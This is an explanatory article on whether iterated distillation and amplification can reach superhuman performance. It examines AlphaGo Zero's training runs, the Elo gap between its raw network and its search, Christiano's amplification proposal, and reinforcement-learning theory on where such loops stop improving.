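# Where iterated distillation and amplification may stall before reaching superhuman performance

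## What is the ladder of amplification and distillation?

Iterated distillation and amplification is a method for training an AI system on improved versions of its own answers. The system first gets extra computation for each problem, for example to search ahead in a board game or write out a long chain of reasoning, which lets it find better answers than it would give immediately. Training then changes the system so that it gives these better answers without the extra computation, and the cycle repeats with the improved system.

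Amplification means making a model perform better by spending more computation on each problem, without changing its weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts). Distillation means training a model to directly produce the answers that its amplified version needed more computation to reach. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, compared the process of alternating between the two to a ladder. Performance jumps when the model gets perhaps a thousand times as much computation. It drops again after distillation, when the new model runs with much less computation, but this model is a little better than the one before it.

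The best-known example of this method is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind announced in October 2017 (Silver and Hassabis, 2017). *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how it began with random moves, saw no human games, and became far stronger than any human player. Interest in the method has since spread beyond games. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, names it as a way AI companies might reach a form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive their own further progress.

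### Policies, values and ratings

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. A value estimate is a number for how well the situation is likely to turn out. In AlphaGo Zero a single neural network supplies both. Given a board position s, the network f with weights θ returns

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

where p lists a probability for every point on the board and for passing, 362 numbers in all, and v runs from −1 (the player to move will lose) to +1 (the player to move will win).

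The raw model is this network on its own, playing whichever move has the highest probability in p. The amplified model is the same network together with a search. The gap is the difference in strength between the two at the same point in training. The ladder depends on this gap, because without it there is nothing to distil. AlphaGo Zero got its training data from self-play, playing both sides of every game. Self-play needs no human experts and always provides an opponent of the right strength.

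To measure strength, researchers use the Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score. A win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and a draw as one half. The expected score of player A against player B is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A stands 200 points above B, the power of ten is 10^(−0.5), or about 0.32, and A should score 1/1.32, about 76%. At 400 points the figure rises to 91%. (Silver and colleagues print the formula with e in place of 10, which would give only 62% for 200 points. They also state that 200 points corresponds to a 75% chance of winning, so the usual form is evidently what they meant.)

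Only differences between ratings matter on this scale, so adding 1,000 points to every player changes no prediction. That makes the choice of opponents important. Silver and colleagues warn that the AlphaGo programs' ratings come out unrealistically high when they are based only on games among the programs. They therefore included the results of earlier matches against two human professionals, Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, to tie the scale to human play.

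### One round of AlphaGo Zero's training

Each round starts with amplification. Before every move, AlphaGo Zero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores likely continuations of the position with the network's move probabilities and value estimates as its guide. The search consists of 1,600 simulations and takes about 0.4 seconds. A simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree of continuations explored so far, and at each position s along the way it picks the move a with the largest value of

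Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where U(s,a) = c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q is the average value estimate of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. P is the probability that the network gave the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The search favors moves that have turned out well so far, with a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried. The bonus shrinks with every visit, so in the long run the choice depends on Q.

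The search can come to favor a move to which the network gave a low probability. As an invented example, suppose the search has run 100 simulations from some position, and let c be 1. Move A has a network probability of 60%, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10. Move B has a probability of 5%, four visits and an average value of 0.30. The bonus for A is 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.07, so its total is 0.17. The bonus for B is 0.05 × 10/5, or 0.10, so its total is 0.40. The next simulation goes to B because its total is higher. If the averages hold up, B will have the great majority of the visits by the end of the search.

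When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it once. The resulting value goes into the average Q of every move on the path, and each of those moves gains one visit. Earlier versions of AlphaGo also played fast games to the end from such positions, but AlphaGo Zero does not. Because the bonus is proportional to P, the search could miss a strong move that the network gives a tiny probability, so self-play mixes random noise into the probabilities at the root of the tree, with a weight of one quarter.

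AlphaGo Zero turns the search's visit counts into a new set of move probabilities π, with π_a proportional to N(s,a)^(1/τ). For the first 30 moves of a self-play game, τ equals 1, so the program picks each move with a probability proportional to its visits, which keeps the games varied. After that, τ goes towards zero, so the program in effect plays the most visited move. These search probabilities usually give much stronger moves than p does. The rules determine the winner at the end of the game, and the program stores each position s with its search probabilities π and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not.

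Distillation then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises value estimates that are far from the actual result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities p equal the search probabilities π. In the invented position, where B received 90% of the visits, move B contributes 2.7 to this term when the network gives it a probability of 5%, but only 0.1 when the network gives it 90%. The last term keeps the weights small so that the network does not memorise its data. Its constant c is not the one used in the search.

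Training draws on positions from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 steps, the newest network plays 400 games against the best one so far, both using search, and replaces it in generating self-play games only if it wins more than 55% of them. The new network then guides the search better in the next batch of 25,000 games, which yields better training targets, and so on. The longest run produced 29 million games, or about 1,160 batches, which fits Ord's recollection of more than a thousand steps up the ladder.

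This loop uses two kinds of information. The search supplies π, whose quality depends on the network that guides the search. The rules of Go determine the result z, so they act as the verifier, which judges whether an answer is right. Even in the first games, when both sides play at random, one side wins, so the network has a real outcome to learn from.

### Expert iteration and Christiano's proposal

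*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) proposed the same alternation in May 2017, before AlphaGo Zero appeared in print, under the name expert iteration. The paper tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The method uses tree search for planning and a neural network for generalisation. Distillation is useful because a search analyses one position at a time and its findings are of little use in the next game, while a network trained on many such findings can apply them to positions that no search has examined.

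Expert iteration takes positions from games that the raw network plays, and uses search to find better moves for those positions. But in AlphaGo Zero the amplified player plays the games, so the value estimate comes to reflect how a game would go between two players who search.

On 19 October 2017, the day after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, called the program a proof of concept for a strategy to keep powerful AI systems aligned with what people want (Christiano 2017, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*). He worried that reinforcement learning needs a reward, and nobody knows how to write down one that captures everything people care about. AlphaGo Zero suggested a way around this. He described it as taking a procedure that improves policies and converging towards a fixed point, a policy that the procedure leaves unchanged.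 If people could find a procedure that made a model more capable without spoiling its aims, they could use that procedure in the same loop.

In Christiano's version, amplification works by breaking questions into pieces. A person receives a question too hard to answer directly, such as which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. The person splits it into smaller questions about costs, routes and risks, passes each one to a copy of the model, and combines the replies into an answer. The model then trains to give that answer in a single step. At first the model's replies are useless, so it can only learn to copy what the person manages alone. Once it can handle easy questions, the person can use it to help answer slightly harder ones, and the range of questions it can handle grows from there. This can work even if the help is inefficient, because a team of ten copies that does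 only 10% better than one copy still gives the model something to learn from.

This version has no outside result to check answers against. A transit plan has no win or loss, at least not for decades, so the only standard for a good answer is how the person chooses to combine the pieces. This makes the method usable where no verifier exists, which was its purpose, but it also removes a check that the loop in Go has. A commenter on Christiano's post noted that somebody eventually wins a game of Go, which keeps the move probabilities from drifting away from reality. A reply granted that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable for that reason.

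A year later, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) reported the first experiments. They trained a model on five toy problems, including finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points and applying a reshuffling of 64 items up to 63 times. A short hand-written program took the place of the person. For the reshuffling task, it used the fact that applying the shuffle 2k times is the same as applying it k times and then k times again. The model never trained on the correct answers to the full problems, yet it learned almost as fast as a model that did, though it used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 example decompositions per task, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of worked answers. The results show that the loop can be stable without an outside reward. But these problems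 all split neatly by a known recipe so, as Christiano and colleagues say, the results don't show whether people can split up real tasks.

### Ord's question

Ord returned to the idea in 2025 because language models had begun to benefit substantially from long reasoning. A company could let a model reason at great length, train a new model to give the final answers immediately, and repeat the cycle, perhaps every hour. The expense would come during training, and customers would get a better model that was cheap to run. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord thought this exact recipe was more likely than not to fail, but he took seriously the possibility that something similar could work. The process might stop improving the model as early as the first step.

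His doubt goes back to Go, where improvement ended when training could no longer distil any advantage from the amplified player. The stopping point is the level at which further rounds no longer improve the raw model. It cannot be above perfect play, which is play that no opponent can improve on. The headroom is the distance between the best human performance and perfect performance. Noughts and crosses has none, because a careful child already plays it perfectly. Go turned out to have a lot, and AlphaGo Zero was far above the best human play before its gains ended.

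The method does not guarantee such a result. The ladder could also stall, which means reaching its stopping point while the best humans are still ahead. Ord suggested, without naming any, that there may be other games in which this would happen and further rounds would never lead to superhuman play.

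## Where did the climb stop in Go?

AlphaGo Zero's three-day and 40-day results come from separate training runs with different networks, but Ord describes them as a single climb. In his account, the program had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, after 36 hours. It could beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 within 72 hours, and it reached a plateau after 40 days. DeepMind's announcement can be read the same way. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program won 100–0 after three days and "became even stronger" after 40.

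The three-day run used a network with 20 residual blocks, which are bundles of two layers. Every result up to and including the 100–0 match came from this run. For the 40-day run, Silver and colleagues doubled the network to 40 blocks and started again from random moves. They used the network from the three-day run only to retune the search settings.

| | Three-day run | 40-day run |
|---|---|---|
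| Residual blocks | 20 | 40 |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Training steps (2,048 positions each) | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Match with two hours per player | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. It used the same training method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and had some handcrafted Go knowledge built in.

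A table in a Go forum thread, *AlphaZero paper published in journal*, puts the three-day version at 4,350 on DeepMind's rating scale and the 40-day version at 5,185. The 40-day version used a network twice as deep and trained on six times as many games, so these ratings can't separate the effect of size from the effect of longer training. If the same network had gained those 835 points from another 37 days of training, that would be good evidence that repeated training can keep improving play long after the rapid early gains.

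It is also unclear whether the 20-block network had reached its limit by the third day. Around the time of the announcement, a participant in a public online question session with David Silver and Julian Schrittwieser, two of the program's developers, asked whether the smaller network had been reaching its limit. Schrittwieser addressed only the participant's other questions.

### A gap of 2,130 points

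After the 40-day run, Silver and colleagues held a tournament among their programs with five seconds of thinking time per move. They also entered the raw network, and the ratings were as follows.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui in October 2015) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's raw network | 3,055 |

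AlphaGo Zero is therefore rated 2,130 Elo points higher with search than without it. The Elo formula gives the raw network an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(2,130/400)), or about 0.0000047, against the version with search, which means it should win roughly one game in 211,000.

This figure is an extrapolation, because nobody played the hundreds of thousands of games that would test it. The full program would win almost every game against the raw network, which would reveal little about the size of the gap, so most of the information has to come from the players in between. The gaps are 89 points from the raw network to AlphaGo Fan, 595 from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Lee, 1,119 from AlphaGo Lee to Master, and 327 from Master to AlphaGo Zero.

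The 327-point step looks sound. It predicts that AlphaGo Zero would score 87% against Master, and AlphaGo Zero scored 89% in their separate 100-game match. The 1,119-point step is much less reliable. It implies that AlphaGo Lee would beat Master about once in 630 games, and if AlphaGo Lee won three times in that many games instead of once, the estimate would fall by about 190 points.

Another bias probably makes the gap look too large. Silver said in the question session that AlphaGo, because it learns from self-play, is "specially good at defeating weaker versions of itself". He was explaining why he wouldn't draw conclusions about human players from the programs' handicap games, in which Master beat AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Lee beat AlphaGo Fan, each time giving the weaker program three stones. The same caution applies to the raw network because it is AlphaGo Zero's own network with the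 search removed.

The 2,130-point gap also overstates how much the raw network could still gain from distillation. The network learned from searches of 0.4 seconds per move, while the tournament allowed five seconds. The gap between the network and the searches it learned from was therefore smaller, though probably still very large.

### Did the gains run out?

Ord writes that after 40 days the raw network could no longer meaningfully improve its predictions of the amplified player. He counts 1,160 rounds up to that point, one for each batch of self-play games. This count reflects how much data the run produced, but not every batch came from a stronger player than the last. A new network took over self-play only if it won more than 55% of its test games, which corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points. Otherwise, the same player produced another batch. Each batch replaced only a twentieth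 of the training pool, so the run replaced the whole pool 58 times.

Silver and colleagues don't claim that the run had reached a plateau. Their closest remark is that pure reinforcement learning has better "asymptotic performance" than training on human games, but this compares two methods and doesn't establish that either had levelled off. Their learning curve plots the player's rating, with search, over the 40 days.

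The program's improvement certainly slowed. In the three-day run, it went from random play to an Elo rating of about 4,350. In the 40-day run, according to a participant in Silver's question session, it took about 23 days to pass Master and finished about 300 points above it. If that is right, it gained an average of a little under 20 points a day over the last 17 days, which is slow compared with the first days. The average doesn't show whether the rating was flat in the last few days.

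Several people in the session asked why training had stopped at 40 days, and one thought the program was still improving. Silver cited "people and resources and priorities", and added that if training had run for three months, people might still be wondering about six. By then DeepMind had retired AlphaGo and moved its staff and hardware to other projects.

The training schedule may also explain some of the slowdown. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, started at 0.01, and Silver and colleagues lowered it in stages, reaching 0.0001 after 600,000 steps. The three-day run spent only its last 100,000 steps at this lowest rate, while the 40-day run spent 2.5 million of its 3.1 million steps there. Smaller steps let a network settle more precisely, but they also make it change more slowly, even if the search is still finding better moves.

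None of this settles Ord's claim, because his claim is about the raw network and the published curve shows the strength of the player with search. The raw network has only one rating, from the end of the run. Silver and colleagues found that the network's first choice matched a professional's move 49.0% of the time after three days of training and 51.3% for the 40-day network. But match rate is a poor measure of strength, because a 20-block network that learned only from human games matched 54.3% of the moves and was still a much weaker player than the self-taught one.

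Thomas Anthony, the first author of the expert iteration paper, asked Silver for the missing evidence. He wanted to know how the raw network and the search compared as training went on, and whether the improvement from search ever diminished. Silver thanked him for his paper but did not address the question.

The gains had therefore slowed a great deal by the time DeepMind ended the run, but nobody has shown that they had stopped. The 40-day result is best read as a lower limit on the strength that network could have reached. Nobody knows how much stronger it could have become with another three months of training.

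### How strong was the raw network?

The stopping point is the strength of the raw network playing on its own, which Ord puts at roughly the level of a human professional. The ratings partly support him. The raw network was rated 3,055, which is 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the program that used 176 graphics processors and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. At that gap, the raw network would be expected to score about 37% against AlphaGo Fan. The table in *AlphaZero paper published in journal* puts Fan Hui himself at about 3,000. In an online discussion, one person found that 3,055 would rank 465th in the world on a list of human ratings, but had not checked whether the two scales match.

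Another participant in that discussion thought they did not. This person first estimated that raw networks of this kind played at about 3 dan on the amateur scale, where the grades for strong players rise from 1 dan. That is perhaps equivalent to a chess rating of 1,800, well below a master's 2,200. After looking at newer networks, the participant raised the estimate to between 4 and 6 dan. Even 6 dan is somewhat weaker than a professional. These estimates are informal and concern other programs' networks.

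Part of the disagreement may come from the rating scale, which is tied to human play largely through ten games, five against Fan Hui and five against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Fan won all five of its games, which shows that it was stronger than Fan Hui but not by how much. The raw network's rating comes from games against programs and may not carry over to games against people.

Either way, the raw network was well short of the best human players. The World Economic Forum (2017) gave a rating of about 3,700 for Ke Jie, then the best player in the world, and the forum table has Lee Sedol at around 3,600. Ord puts the best humans in the low 3,000s, about level with the raw network, which is several hundred points too low. Against a player rated 3,700, the raw network should score about 2.4%, or one win in 42 games. If it played like a strong amateur, its chances were worse.

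With search, AlphaGo Zero was far beyond any human player, but its raw network, playing without search, was still below the best humans after 29 million games. This makes it a less straightforward success for iterated distillation and amplification, because Ord's proposal for language models depends on the distilled model, which takes little compute to run, and in Go that model did not reach superhuman play. If the run had ended at a plateau, the raw network would count as having stalled, even though the amplified model was superhuman. But DeepMind ended the run while the program's rating may still have been rising, so the record doesn't show whether the raw network would eventually have become superhuman.

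### Was 2017 a ceiling for Go?

AlphaGo Zero had probably not come close to perfect play. In the question session, Silver called optimal play infeasible and said that there would always be weaknesses. Schrittwieser said in the same session that White won about 55% of the games in DeepMind's experiments. White receives 7.5 points for moving second, and the half point rules out a tie, so the same colour would win every game if both sides played perfectly. The colour with the forced win must therefore have lost at least 45% of the games, making at least one mistake in each loss. This evidence is only suggestive, because some of the mistakes may come from the randomness that self-play adds on purpose.

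Later programs should offer a more direct test, but they are hard to compare with the 40-day version. AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, won 61% of its games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, according to *AlphaZero paper published in journal*. That score implies a lead of about 78 points, which would put AlphaZero near 4,430. The thread's table puts it at about 4,500. Both figures are several hundred points below the 40-day version's rating.

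Silver expected the method to go much further. The chess.com article *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength* reports a podcast interview in which he predicted that a rerun of AlphaZero with more computing power would beat its predecessor 100–0. Another rerun a couple of years later would beat that system 100–0, and the pattern would continue for at least the rest of his life. He called this a falsifiable hypothesis. It requires large gains, because a player needs a lead of about 860 points to have even a 50% chance of winning 100 games in a row. Three such steps would take a Go program from 5,185 to nearly 7,800. Perfect play sets an upper limit, but nobody knows how many steps it would take to reach it.

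KataGo, an open-source project by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, is the later program most relevant to the question. Eric Jang, a former Google DeepMind robotics researcher who has been rebuilding AlphaGo, says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that in 2020 KataGo cut the computation needed to train a very strong Go program from scratch by a factor of 40. Most Go players who train against an AI now use it. But Jang isn't certain whether it is stronger than AlphaGo Zero.

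That doubt is hard to remove. DeepMind said in the question session that AlphaGo's code was too intricate to release, so outsiders can't simply set up a match. Comparing the rating of one of KataGo's current networks with AlphaGo Zero's 5,185 wouldn't help either, because ratings from separate pools of opponents aren't comparable. A family of programs could gain thousands of points on its own scale while its lead over AlphaGo Zero remained unknown.

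If a very strong program now takes a fortieth of the computation it once did to train, the amount DeepMind used in 2017 would allow far more training today, and possibly a larger network. The 2017 level would then be the ceiling only if the extra computation added no strength. DeepMind's own two runs suggest it would add some, since the 40-day run used roughly twelve times the computation of the three-day run (six times the games, with a network twice as deep) and ended about 835 points higher. Jang adds that, with language models to help write the code, a few thousand dollars of rented computing now does what once took a team at DeepMind and millions of dollars.

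The informal reports also suggest that raw networks kept improving after 2017 as they grew larger. The person who had put them at 3 dan raised the estimate to perhaps 6 dan without any search, because the largest public networks had become stronger. Even on this estimate, they remained below the best professionals.

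## What determines the stopping point?

Each round of the ladder adds strength through amplification and loses some of it in distillation, so the stopping point depends on how the gain and the loss change as the model improves. Let s be the raw model's strength in Elo points, g(s) the points that amplification adds, and d(s) the points that distillation loses. The next round starts at

s + g(s) − d(s)

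The raw model improves as long as g is larger than d, and stops improving when the two are equal. AlexMennen (2018) made an informal version of this argument in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*. AlphaGo Zero's retrained network only approximates the search, so retraining should lose some capability. Since the program kept improving, the search must have added more than retraining lost.

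Suppose amplification always adds 1,000 points, while distillation loses d = 200 + 0.4s points, where s is the raw model's current strength.

| Raw model at start | Amplified model | Lost in distillation | Raw model at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| 800 | 1,800 | 520 | 1,280 |
| 1,280 | 2,280 | 712 | 1,568 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The last row is the stopping point, where the loss has grown to equal the gain. If the best human is rated 2,500, the raw model stalls 500 points below that human, but the amplified model is 500 points above and should score about 95% against them. If amplification adds only 600 points, the raw model stops at 1,000 and the amplified model at 1,600, both far below the human.

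The stopping point in this example is sensitive to both the gain and the distillation loss. It equals (g − 200)/0.4, so each extra point of gain raises it by 2.5 points. If distillation lost 30% of the model's strength instead of 40%, the first model would stop at about 2,667 and pass the human without any search. Rapid early progress is a poor guide to the stopping point. Each round covers 40% of the remaining distance whether the model stops at 1,000 or 2,000, so the two learning curves have the same shape.

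This account simplifies real training. The loss d includes whatever the network could still have learned from the same data with more training, so improvement may slow because training was too short. Two equally strong models may also benefit differently from amplification, which a single number for strength doesn't capture.

### Three ways the climb can end

Progress may stop while the amplified model is still stronger than the raw model. Amplification still finds better moves, but distillation loses as much as amplification adds. The invented model stops like this, with a gap of 1,000 points. AlphaGo Zero's gap of 2,130 points would also fit this pattern if its run had reached its stopping point.

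The gap may also close because the model has reached perfect play. Search can't improve on a model that already plays noughts and crosses perfectly.

The gap between the model's play and the search's may also close while the model is still making mistakes. The model's judgement guides the search, so if certain errors in that judgement mislead the search, it returns the same bad moves and the model learns nothing new from distillation. Nim, a game of taking counters from heaps, may be an example.

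A closed gap looks the same in the last two cases, so researchers need an outside standard, such as a game with a known solution or a stronger opponent, to tell them apart. A larger network or longer training may help when the gap is open, but neither will help much if the search has stopped finding errors.

Shrinking gains don't show whether a system will reach the maximum possible performance or stall below it. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, prove that if AI agents repeatedly revise their own code and quality has a fixed maximum, the gains must shrink towards zero because they can't add up to more than the distance to that maximum. But gains of 400, 200, 100 and so on add up to 800 points whether perfect play is 800 or 5,000 points away.

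### The policy improvement theorem

In an idealised version of the ladder, perfect play is the only possible ending. Let x be a position and π a policy. V^π(x) is the expected result from x when π chooses every move, and Q^π(x,a) is the expected result of playing move a first and following π afterwards. Suppose a new policy π′ satisfies

Σ_a π′(a|x) · Q^π(x,a) ≥ V^π(x)

in every position. Then V^π′(x) ≥ V^π(x) in every position. This is the policy improvement theorem. To see why it holds, let the player use π′ for one move and then return to π. By assumption the expected result is no worse. Using π′ for the next move as well doesn't make it worse either, and repeating the argument for every later move gives a player who always uses π′.

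Policy iteration computes Q^π exactly, switches to the move with the highest Q in every position, and repeats. A finite problem has finitely many such policies, and each new one is better than the last until the policy is optimal, so the process must reach an optimal policy. *Simulation-based search* (Silver and Barreto, 2022) defines a similar improvement operator, which never makes a policy worse and leaves its value unchanged only if the policy is already optimal. This definition rules out a search that fails to find the model's remaining mistakes.

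AlphaGo Zero doesn't meet these conditions. It can't compute exact values for the more than 10^170 legal positions in Go, and it can't change its policy in one position without affecting others, because the same network weights determine its policy in every position. Silver and Barreto describe AlphaZero's training step as a projection. The search produces a target policy, and training moves the network towards the closest policy that its weights can represent. Any part of the target policy that the network can't represent is part of the distillation loss.

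### How much can errors cost?

Approximate policy iteration uses estimated values in place of exact ones. The classic bound on how far it can end up from optimal play is

lim sup (k → ∞) max_x [V*(x) − V^π_k(x)] ≤ 2γε / (1 − γ)²

V* is the value of optimal play, and π_k is the policy after k rounds. ε is the largest error in the estimated value of the current policy, over all positions and rounds. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step it is delayed. The left side is the largest shortfall that keeps recurring however long the process runs. It takes this form because the policies may never settle, so the stopping point may be a range of strengths rather than a single level.

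The multiplier on ε is 180 when γ = 0.9 and 19,800 when γ = 0.99. *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies* (2013) cites an example by Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis in which the loss is as large as the bound allows. A better guarantee therefore needs a different algorithm or further assumptions. For example, if the policies converge, the bound may shrink by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), according to *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007), which would reduce the multiplier from 180 to 18 at γ = 0.9.

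Typical losses can be much smaller than the bound. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) works through a two-state toy problem about whether to keep or replace an engine. It uses a related bound for a single improvement step, 2γε/(1 − γ), where ε now measures how far the value estimates are from the optimal values. The estimates come from a policy that chooses at random, so ε is large, about 4.01. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 72.1, but the actual loss after one step is only 2.31, about 3% of the bound. Repeated improvement reaches the optimal policy in two steps.

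The bound is no help for Go. Results run from −1 to +1, so no policy can fall short of optimal play by more than 2. At γ = 0.99, the bound would be below 2 only if every value estimate were accurate to about 0.0001. In Go, though, a win counts the same however many moves it takes, so γ is 1 and the bound is infinite. *Performance Bounds for Policy-Based Average Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) avoids a similar problem by analysing average reward per step, but this is poorly suited to a game with one result at the end.

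### What changes with two players

The policy improvement theorem treats the opponent as a fixed part of the environment, but in self-play the opponent improves too. A new network might beat the previous one and still do worse against a third player. AlphaGo Zero's 55% test only compared the newest network with the best one so far.

Some of the theory for a single decision-maker carries over to two-player games. *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2013) extends known error bounds for approximate value functions to two opponents, and the bounds remain tight. But proofs that a learning method converges are harder to extend. *Provably Efficient Policy Optimization for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2021) explains that each player's environment keeps changing as the other adapts, so the single-player proofs don't apply directly.

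A more direct argument applies to games like Go, where nothing is hidden, provided that every game ends within a fixed number of moves. Suppose each round computes exact values for the current self-play policy and then chooses the best move for whichever side is to play. After one round, play is perfect in every position one move from the end. After two rounds, it is perfect two moves from the end, because the replies are already perfect, and so on back to the opening. Play may not get stronger in every round, but it must eventually become perfect.

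This argument requires exact values and a separate update for every position. A network has neither, so a mistake it makes near the end of the game can spoil the values it learns for earlier positions.

### Deeper lookahead

A search that looks h moves ahead picks the first move of the best h-move plan. It judges each plan by

r_0 + γr_1 + … + γ^(h−1) r_(h−1) + γ^h v(x_h)

where the r terms are the rewards along the way and v is the estimated value of the final position. *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls the resulting policy h-greedy. Errors in v count for less as h grows, because they have a weight of γ^h. In the engine problem, looking ten steps ahead would reduce the bound on the loss from 72.1 to 27.9.

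Deeper lookahead reaches the same stopping point in fewer rounds if the values are exact, and it may raise the stopping point if they contain errors. In Go, however, γ is 1, so the weight on v doesn't shrink with depth. Deeper search has to help there by reaching the end of the game instead, or at least positions that the network judges more accurately.

The computation required also rises quickly with search depth. A full search to depth h of a game with A legal moves examines about A^h sequences, as *Planning and Learning with Adaptive Lookahead* (2022) points out. With 250 legal moves, that is 62,500 sequences at a depth of two and about 3.9 billion at a depth of four. Monte Carlo tree search avoids most of this computation by sampling, but it may miss a crucial move.

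Lookahead also makes distillation riskier. *Acceleration in Policy Optimization* (2023) cites a result by Efroni and colleagues that, with lookahead of more than one step, moving a policy only part of the way towards the new one may fail to improve it, although switching completely would still be safe. For example, a sacrifice may win only if the player finds the right follow-up three moves later. A network that learns the sacrifice but not the follow-up becomes weaker, even though it is imitating a stronger player. Distillation usually changes a policy only part of the way, so the network can lose more strength than the fraction of moves it gets wrong would suggest.

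### What AlphaZero's search is optimising

The results so far assume that the search picks the best move according to its values. AlphaZero's search does something gentler, as Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out. The visit counts that AlphaZero uses as training targets approximate the solution of

maximise over y: Σ_a q(a) · y(a) − λ_N · KL(π_θ, y)

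Here y is a set of move probabilities and q(a) is the search's value for move a, so the first term is the average value of a move chosen from y. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far y is from the network's probabilities π_θ. The multiplier λ_N sets how heavily that difference is penalized. With N simulations and |A| legal moves, λ_N equals c√N/(|A| + N), where c is the search's exploration constant. When N is much larger than |A|, quadrupling N roughly halves λ_N.

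In an invented position with two moves, the network gives move A a probability of 95% and move B 5%, while the search values A at 0.10 and B at 0.30. Solving the equation gives B a probability of 55% if λ_N is 0.1, 77% if it is 0.05, and 91% if it is 0.02. More simulations lower λ_N, so the search overrides the network more strongly.

If these values stay the same and training copies the result perfectly, each round shifts more probability to B. The policy stops changing once nearly all the probability is on the moves with the highest search values, whether or not those values are correct. If the search wrongly gives A a higher value than B, each round makes the network more likely to play A, until the network and the search agree on the wrong move. AlphaGo Zero has some protection against this because it also trains its value estimates on the results of finished games, but this helps only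 if self-play reaches positions that expose the error.

Running only a few simulations causes further problems. Visit counts are whole numbers, so five simulations give only coarse probabilities. If the search finds a promising move late, it may end before that move gets many visits, and the target can't raise the probability of a move that the search never tried.

Grill and colleagues tested the effect on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man with a smaller version of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. They compared agents that used ordinary visit counts with agents that used the exact solution to the equation. With 50 simulations per move, the two did about equally well. With five, both did worse, but the agents using the exact solution learned faster and levelled off at a higher score. Most of that advantage came from using the exact solution as the training target.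 The level at which learning stops can therefore depend on how search results are turned into a training target, even when the game and the number of simulations are the same.

### When search makes a policy worse

Amplification can make play worse when the search uses very few simulations. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three moves, worth 0, 0 and 1. The network gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, so a move drawn from the network is worth 0.2 on average. If a search examines only the two most probable moves and plays the better one, it misses the winning move and the expected value falls to 0. In terms of the recurrence, g is negative, and distilling this result would train the network to stop playing its only good move.

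Their remedy adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each move's probability, which makes the move with the highest total a fair draw from the network's policy. The search examines the few moves with the highest totals, adds a term that rises with each move's value, and plays the move with the highest new total. The move the network would have played is always among the candidates, and the search can only replace it with one of equal or greater value. The policy therefore can't get worse as long as the values are correct. In the example, two simulations would find the winning move about 49% of the time, which could raise the expected value from 0.2 to 0.49.

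Danihelka and colleagues trained programs on 9×9 Go with between two and 200 simulations per move, then tested them all with 800. Ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations, while the version with the Gumbel method learned reliably with two. Each result comes from only two training runs, but the difference is large. Iterated distillation and amplification may therefore stall at the first step because of how the search picks moves to examine, even in a game where the same network could improve with only two simulations and a different selection method.

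The difference mostly disappears with a larger search. On full-size Go with 400 simulations, MuZero was already excellent, and the new method did at least as well. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations, so this problem probably doesn't explain why its progress slowed.

### Reachability and obstructions

In 2016, Christiano asked which policies repeated amplification can reach. In his notation, A⁺ is the amplified version of policy A, and A ⪰ B means that people would be at least as happy with A as with B in every situation likely to arise. Policy C is reachable from A if A⁺ ⪰ C, or if some intermediate policy B is reachable from A and C is reachable from B.

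He also described reachability as a chain in which each policy is no better than the amplification of the one before. A commenter pointed out that this condition is too weak, because two policies may each be better in some situations, in which case neither is at least as good as the other. The chain needs each amplified policy to be at least as good as the next policy in the chain.

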